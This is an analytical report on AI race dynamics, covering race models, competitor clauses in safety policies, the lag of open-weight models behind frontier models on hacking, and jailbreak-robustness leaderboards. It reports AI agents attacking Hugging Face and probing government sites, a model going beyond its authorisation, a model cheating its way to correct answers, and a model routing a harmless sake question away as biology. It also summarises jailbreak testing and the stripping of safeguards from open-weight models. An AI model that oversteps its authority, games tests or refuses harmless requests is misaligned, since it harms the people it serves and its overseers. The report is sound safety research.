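When decisiveness is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's chances of winning the race, so the state has little reason to do it. Risk mostly rises with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and higher once the remaining steps are clear. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous than the actual state of the technology would.

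Their model also weakens the earlier result about information. Developers who learn about each other may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners to win if they find they are close. In the model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, this switch occurs at m = 6.

Wrongly believing that a rival is close can do as much damage as having a close rival. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials already believed they were behind, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that a leader can race against a rival that is far behind, but it doesn't test Emery-Xu and colleagues'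 model, because they chose it as an illustration.

One of their extensions drops the assumption that only the winner's safety counts. It gives the winner's safety a weight of γ and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ, as if both developers ran dangerous tests along the way. The leader responds to a dangerous follower by taking less care, because its own precautions now remove a smaller part of the danger it faces. If neither side knows any capabilities and enmity is 0.9, moving from γ = 1 to equal weights lowers the safety each chooses by up to 45%. The loser's own failures also add to the risk, since it is usually the weaker side and so has more reason to take risks.

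In another extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies fear a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which the risk depends only on the least careful developer. Every developer releases a product, and looser restrictions make the product stronger. Any developer that is more careful than the least careful one would gain by loosening its restrictions to match, and this would add no risk. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same restrictions, and the one that most wants to win determines how strict they are.

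In Polborn's numerical example, N developers compete, the most reckless of them values victory at π times what it would lose in a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly a better product improves the chance of winning. The chance of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / (1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)).

With two developers, α = 3 and π = 0.1, the risk is 6.7%. If one of them values victory at 0.5 instead, the risk rises to 23%, even though the other is as cautious as before. The example may be too optimistic, because it is always an equilibrium for every developer to be totally reckless. If all the others are reckless, a single careful developer gives up its chance of winning without preventing a catastrophe.

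Polborn also finds that the risk is highest with two developers. In the same example with π = 0.1, it falls to 4.5% with five developers, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat four opponents than one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which he co-wrote a year later, reaches the opposite result. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Splitting the same resources among more firms moves a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

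The two results are compatible because the models differ in what a developer gives up to be careful. In the earlier model, a developer that shows restraint sacrifices only the strength of its product. In the later one, it must divide the same staff and computing power between safety and speed. The second assumption seems closer to how AI companies work, but any argument that more competition must make AI more dangerous, or less dangerous, relies on an assumption of this kind.

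The effect of extra resources also depends on the number of firms. When there are few, AGI has a positive expected value for a firm that achieves it, and each firm can use extra resources to increase both safety and speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, and extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well stay and try to win.

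Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that leaders can improve their rivals' behaviour. If one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, the others should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt every developer whoever caused it, so each developer expects the same loss whether it deploys early or late. An enormous catastrophe therefore deters early deployment no more than a small one would. This result depends on developers being able to do little to change the risk by holding back. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Polborn, a developer's restraint does change the risk, and developers who fear a disaster more take more care.

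All these models assume that winning brings a large reward. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), writing at OpenAI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent, because later companies can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its customers. The competition may also have no end point, though a small gap between companies would still put pressure on all of them. Customers, courts and regulators give companies some reason to make safe products, but Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker in AI than in most industries, partly because buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is.

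They also cite research suggesting that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows, which would favour policies that keep followers well behind. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk only if enmity is low, and raises it if enmity is high. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is not very capable or only moderately hostile won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

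### Rules for matching a careless rival

Some developers' safety policies take pressure from rivals into account. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the policies of thirteen organisations for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in London. At least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

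OpenAI's April 2025 policy is the most detailed. It allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

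Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could lower them if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to act.

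Meta went further in one respect, treating a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this rule would excuse any model with an equally dangerous competitor, although Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies it. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. In September 2025 it removed a sentence making its adoption of safety measures depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but kept the option of weaker security for models no more capable than public models with less protection.

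The argument for such clauses is strongest for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, refusing the same help elsewhere may achieve little. But Williams and colleagues argue that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

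The argument mostly fails for loss of control, because each developer's systems add their own risk. If the leader in the invented example relaxed until its risk rose from 5% to 19%, it would still be more careful than the follower, whose risk is 20%, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would fall from 76% to 65%. Read honestly, OpenAI's policy would forbid this, since the overall risk would clearly have increased. Whether the policy works in practice depends on how well the company can judge that increase.

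A leader that wanted to relax its safeguards because a rival's were weaker would have to judge the rival's model as well as its own, and judging its own is already hard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protection without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required it. Competitors don't publish all their safeguards, and the leader would be a poor judge of them because it would save money by finding them inadequate. Williams and colleagues say that no airline regulator would let a company lower its standards because a competitor had killed more people. They fear that one careless developer could set the standard for the industry, or that many small relaxations could add up unnoticed.

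This evidence comes from the wording of the companies' policies, which shows what they allow themselves to do rather than what they have done. The wording does show that several leading developers expected a careless rival to affect their own precautions, and thought this reasonable enough to put in writing.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced its policy with a new version built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the leader's rule in the race with public capabilities, where the size of the lead determines how careful the leader can be.

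One can defend the change on the same grounds as the old competitor clause. If several companies are about equally advanced, a pause by one hardly delays the arrival of dangerous AI and may hand the lead to a less careful one. But if all the leading companies reason this way, none will pause when the race is close, which is when the models predict the least care.

Events later in the year fit the models less well. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It did so after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that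 it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after more trouble with its agents. The Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, that the company had paused training and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

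These were costly decisions by companies in close competition, and they are evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a leader to stop. The shelved release is perhaps the best evidence, because OpenAI acted on test results for a model the public had never used. The pauses in training are harder to interpret. They followed failures of the company's own systems, and in September Axios reported that OpenAI faced a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack. A company that stops to repair a fault or satisfy politicians may not be willing to stop for a danger it only foresees. The August pauses were also short and covered only part of each company's work.

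OpenAI's rivals didn't all stop at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced its new frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first. OpenAI couldn't count on others to wait for it, though neither release proves that either company was careless.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed this problem on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment.

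Altman's reply resembles what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict when one firm makes a credible commitment. But both companies promised outside scrutiny, which slows them relatively little, and left the slowdown to a joint agreement. This fits the argument by Askell and colleagues that cooperation is easier when a company loses little if others don't reciprocate. The companies may also be acting out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

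A joint slowdown would need the cooperation of companies that don't want one. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry had no need to slow down, although he mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump ruled out government "brakes" later that month. If only some leaders slow down, their rivals may catch up, and in the race model a smaller lead leaves less room for safety. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If followers gain 0.2 on it during a pause, it can maintain only 0.3 afterwards, unless it has used the pause to reduce how much its precautions slow it down by at least 40%.

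## Where do dangerous capabilities appear first, and how soon do others have them?

In the race models, a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, and real leads seem to be short. The developers known to have reached dangerous levels of capability first in 2025 and 2026 were large American companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI. On most tests, the best open-weight models matched those companies' models four to seven months later.

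### Who crossed the danger levels first

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since late 2023. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model first beat biologists with PhDs on the institute's biology questions in 2024. In 2025 a model first completed hacking tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience.

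Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 helped non-experts get almost twice as far through a procedure relevant to bioweapons as the internet alone did. Earlier Claude models had given modest help or no statistically significant help. Gleave adds that by the end of 2025, a wide variety of models were reaching or approaching danger thresholds for such weapons.

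Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026, the company wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2.

OpenAI's policy sets two danger levels for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a new model as High, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

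These dates come from companies judging their own models. A developer that never tests for a dangerous capability won't report one, so a list of these reports can make careful developers look more dangerous than careless ones. Tests by outsiders are better evidence.

One such AISI test, called "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network. The attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got only partway through.

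OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed later that month. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts the progress of these two models among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has observed. Anthropic had stressed the unusual risks of Mythos Preview, but Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* takes AISI's results as a sign that several leading companies were reaching similar capabilities.

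*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four closed models had finished the attack "The Last Ones" by July, and that the best two did so in six and seven of their ten attempts. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish as an open-weight model by 27 July. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview.

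On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The lag is therefore three or four months for an attacker who needs only one success, and longer for one who needs the model to succeed most of the time. The simulated network has no active defenders and was built with a route for the attacker, so a model that finishes the test may still fail against a well-defended company.

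### How long followers take

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months in general capability between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured capability with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it calculated the lag by counting back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

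The average lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is generous to open-weight models, and the average lag grows to six months if the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the older model's.

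For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it appeared in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so on these estimates Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the plausible range is 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two could count as level under the more generous rule.

Epoch gives two reasons why even six months may underestimate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Epoch can't include a model without enough public results.

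AISI measured the lag in hacking alone, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI has less confidence in the network result because it comes from fewer tests. A model may also have the necessary hacking skill but stall because it can't plan over a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

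Neither estimate applies to every capability. In hacking, the lag has shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI found through most of 2025. In general capability, it has grown slightly from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months. A single model's lag can also differ between capabilities. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a model from December 2025, but in hacking to one from February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in which open-weight models trailed by about seven months. None of these tests measures how far followers lag in helping with biological weapons or in evading human control.

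Later tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, give conflicting results even about hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, describes it as comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks on software. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance.

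The US government estimated the lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's index of hacking tests to estimate a longer lag. Counting from August, that longer lag would put GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview.

The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

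There may be no lag on some narrower tasks. In November another security firm, A Security, compared models at finding planted flaws in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat all five closed models, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The firm tested no Anthropic model, and it ran the models inside its own hacking software.

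Test scores can also overstate what a model can do with unfamiliar software. Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that researchers had inserted into open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used its memory of the original code. Closed models do this too, so it is unclear whether this recall makes the measured lag too short or too long.

A lag in time also doesn't show how much more capable the leaders' models are now. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. By then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the leaders' recent jumps.

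### How capabilities spread, and what could slow them

Followers catch up partly because training a model of a given quality takes less and less computing power. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, but scores 20 points higher on the general index. Running a model of a given quality also requires less powerful hardware over time. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

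Followers can also copy methods. Gleave recalls that a few years ago developers published nearly all the main ideas needed to train a language model. Sometimes knowing that an approach works may be enough. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The first really capable open-weight model of this kind, DeepSeek-R1, appeared four months later, although *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that it didn't fully catch up. By comparison, open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

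A developer that is behind doesn't always need to train a new model from scratch to catch up. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2. The company says the new hacking ability came from further training on longer and more varied tasks, and it announced the result two months after releasing GLM-5.2.

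Another method, distillation, trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and may transfer some capabilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. In a test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. If the leaders' models refuse to write such attacks, a model trained on their answers would learn little about how to write them.

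Theft would remove the lag, because the thief would get the leader's finished model and need only the hardware to run it. If a developer's security were poor, its model could reach the least careful actor, however careful the developer was in other ways.

Open release has a similar effect on everyone except the developer that trained the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable at hacking that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Once the weights are public, N in the unilateralist's curse counts everyone who can run the model, a much larger group than the companies able to train one.

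A shortage of computing power could slow followers down. Epoch estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models from late 2025 and early 2026 were trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power in its speculative figure for GPT-5. So far this hasn't kept them far behind. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. A shortage might matter more if further progress required very large training runs, or if followers lacked the chips to run a capable model for many users.

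Secrecy has also had limited success. Gleave notes that leading companies no longer reveal even the size of their models and that training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, yet the number of developers at or near the frontier has grown. Keeping a model from the public should be more effective than hiding how it works, since other developers then can't train on its answers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, but GLM-5.3 still reached a similar success rate on one test within months.

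The gap could also widen if leaders use their best models to speed up their own research while followers have only older ones. A lag measured in months might not show this, because the gap in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. If both developers began to advance twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, Epoch's present gap of 8 points would grow to 16.

### Why a lag in months doesn't settle the dispute

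Some dangers, such as help with making a known pathogen, arise once models pass a fixed threshold of capability, and trailing developers' models will pass it too unless something stops them. Gleave wants developers to make every model above such a threshold safe. He would raise the threshold as society becomes more resilient, but not just because somebody has released a stronger model.

The lag only delays the followers' part of this risk. Suppose a follower crosses the threshold L months after the leader and is then r times as likely as the leader to cause a catastrophe in any given month. While the risks are small, the follower's accumulated risk overtakes the leader's when the leader has had the capability for

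rL/(r − 1) months.

If the follower is four times as dangerous, as in the invented example, this happens after about five months with a four-month lag and about nine months with a seven-month lag. The calculation assumes that each developer's monthly risk stays constant. If most of the danger lies in the first weeks with a new capability, before anyone knows how such a system behaves, more of it comes from the leader, and followers can learn from the leader's experience.

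Other dangers come from being ahead. For instance, a government could use the most capable system to seize power. A follower's q for these dangers stays near zero until it takes the lead.

A shorter lag gives careless developers dangerous capabilities sooner, but it also leaves the leader with less power over everyone else. Gleave welcomes a world of many developers because it avoids concentrating power, but he warns that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model".

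Many thresholds also rise, because an attacker needs a better model once defenders have fixed the easiest flaws. Suppose that after the leader crosses a threshold, defences raise it at a fraction d of the speed at which models improve. A follower L months behind then crosses it L/(1 − d) months after the leader. If d is 0.5, a four-month lag becomes eight months, and if d is 1, the follower never crosses it.

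Defenders can raise the threshold for hacking by repairing software, but a repair can also reveal the flaw. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. For biological weapons, d is probably lower because, as Gleave points out, people are harder and more expensive to patch than software. A four-month lag would then give less protection against a pathogen than against a cyberattack.

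## For misuse, does the model with the weakest safeguards set the risk?

Once several developers have models that can help with a weapon or a cyberattack, an attacker can choose between them. If one model refuses, the attacker can put the same request to another, much as floodwater comes over the lowest stretch of a dike. But a model with weak safeguards only matters if the attacker can get access to it and it is good enough for the task. Let bᵢ be the cost of getting past model i's safeguards, cᵢ the model's capability and t the capability that the attack requires. The attacker's price is then

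B = min bᵢ, over the models within reach that have cᵢ ≥ t.

Only the newest models can help with the hardest tasks, so at first the leaders' own safeguards determine how hard it is for a misuser to get that help. Followers' safeguards matter too once their models catch up, which takes four to seven months on most tests.

Switching can also expose the attacker. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, describes three things that could happen first: the attacker finds a model that complies, settles for something less harmful, or attracts the attention of security staff. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and half of them start with a well-protected model that refuses them and half with a weak one that helps everybody. If everyone who is refused switches, all 100 get help. If 20% of those refused give up and the developer catches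 another 10%, 85 people get help. The good safeguards have then stopped 15 attackers, and equally good ones on the weak model would stop the other 85.

An attacker who already knows which model has weak safeguards doesn't need to try the others, and so avoids this risk. Public rankings of safeguards therefore help attackers as well as customers. FAR.AI showed its results to the companies before publication and left operational details out of the published version.

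Real attackers use several models. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research finding that the militant group Boko Haram used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases to design explosive devices. This doesn't prove that the militants switched models because of a refusal, but they had several available.

There is also some evidence that companies catch people who misuse their models. Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. The company banned and reported the accounts of people who misused its models, but a ban alone may not achieve much. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that Anthropic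 blocks accounts from China, yet everyone he knows there has one. Resellers sell new accounts cheaply, so he would require a minimum deposit to make each replacement cost the attacker money.

### What it costs to break the leading models

The most direct comparison of safeguards is *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI technical report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026). They tested four companies' flagship models in June and July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (also known as xAI).

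A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. Timm and colleagues gathered 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The attacks had to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half the requests were technical questions with little legitimate use, and the other half were openly malicious.

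Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They called an attack a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in an area. They counted an answer as a success only if it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

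| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

About 77% of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 in at least one area, and 46% did on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok was cheapest to jailbreak for hacking, at $24. The $14,000 figure for Claude and GPT is a statistical lower bound, since nobody found a universal jailbreak for either whose cost could be measured. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood the attacks.

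An attacker who can use any of the four models pays $58, the price for SpaceXAI's. If SpaceXAI alone strengthened its safeguards, that price could rise to at most $278, because the attacker would then turn to Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't raise it at all by strengthening theirs. The weakest-link argument is therefore right for these four models.

It is much less clear that the model with the weakest safeguards sets the risk in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that an attack costing $58 worked on Grok 4.5 in every area, but the technical report doesn't support this. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The Cognitive Revolution also describes Grok and Gemini as notably robust in biology, the area where misuse could most plausibly kill millions.

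Even so, a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence than it looks. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic graders with human judgements and found that the graders had missed 33% of successful attacks in biology, against 11% in hacking. If the misses were evenly spread, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and fail the test. The misses probably weren't evenly spread, because the same graders found the ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3.

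Timm and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, not whether they were accurate or would have helped a real attacker. The dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as prices. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Such attacks can work on the best-protected models but cost more. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a determined expert can still get past the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks.

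An attacker's persistence makes a large difference. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 closed models against attackers who kept trying over several messages. Attack success rates ranged from about 8% on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88% on one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, with Anthropic's models at 11% to 16% and Gemini 3 Pro at 73%. Nova 2 Lite had done relatively badly against single requests, so the weakest model for one kind of attack may not be the weakest for another. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode roughly halved its failure rate, so a model's vulnerability can also depend on its settings.

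### How quickly the weakest model can change

The ranking may not last long. In *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), the security company F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own index, in agreement with FAR.AI. But a later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third. A vendor's index is not strong evidence, but it suggests that a developer can go from worst to nearly best within a few releases.

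Strong developers' safeguards can also weaken. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in its safety document for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, that it noticed worse resistance to jailbreaks and then adjusted what the models refuse.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, gives newer figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its biological tests, a single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, because getting one harmful answer is much easier than finding an attack that works on most requests. They also understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be 44% on the OpenAI model and 72% on the Google one. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps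 Between AI Models* likewise reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. The same safeguards are much more effective when the company notices the first few attempts and closes the account.

### The least careful developer can be near the frontier

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the flagship models of two large, rich companies. On this evidence, the developer least careful about misuse can be a frontier leader or close to one. A research team that wants to help the least careful developer shouldn't assume that it is a small company.

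The missing defences were also publicly known and affordable. Other companies already use publicly described methods to defend against every class of attack that exposed a weakness in the tests. The *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, which FAR.AI published alongside its results, requires a model to withstand the known attacks in the test and others that are easy to discover. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but failing it shows that the developer hasn't taken precautions that its competitors have. The standard is close to the level of due care that Varian recommends for weakest-link systems.

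Good safeguards take time, and Anthropic and OpenAI had worked on their layered defences for more than a year. But developers' priorities seem to matter too. Gleave recalls reporting severe jailbreaks to two developers, one of which treated them as an emergency while the other replied, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap."

The good results in biology suggest that SpaceXAI and Google can protect a model when they choose to. Gleave thinks biology is better protected partly because all the companies started there and partly because the line between harmless and dangerous questions is clearer. Developers can also be overly cautious in biology. When he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classified the question as biology and switched him to a less capable model. A company can't be that cautious about hacking, because malicious code resembles ordinary code and programmers are among its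 best customers.

A developer that is careful about misuse may still be careless in other ways. OpenAI's model withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test the same month the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Models that anyone can download

FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. It still tests each leading open-weight release, and according to Gleave, it has never needed more than a few hours to break the safeguards on one.

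Most of a closed model's protection is outside the model. The developer runs the model on its own computers, checks inputs and outputs, monitors accounts and can fix a weakness for all users at once. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets none of these protections unless they choose to install them. The model still has the tendency to refuse that the developer trained into its parameters, but anyone who has the parameters can change them. The developer won't know about the change and can't take the model back.

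Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, tried removing the safeguards from several open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, says that doing so is "pretty trivial and low-cost" and that the models' capabilities are quite comparable to those of frontier models. She doubts that anyone will build safeguards that resist tampering. Some developers instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that an attacker could use.

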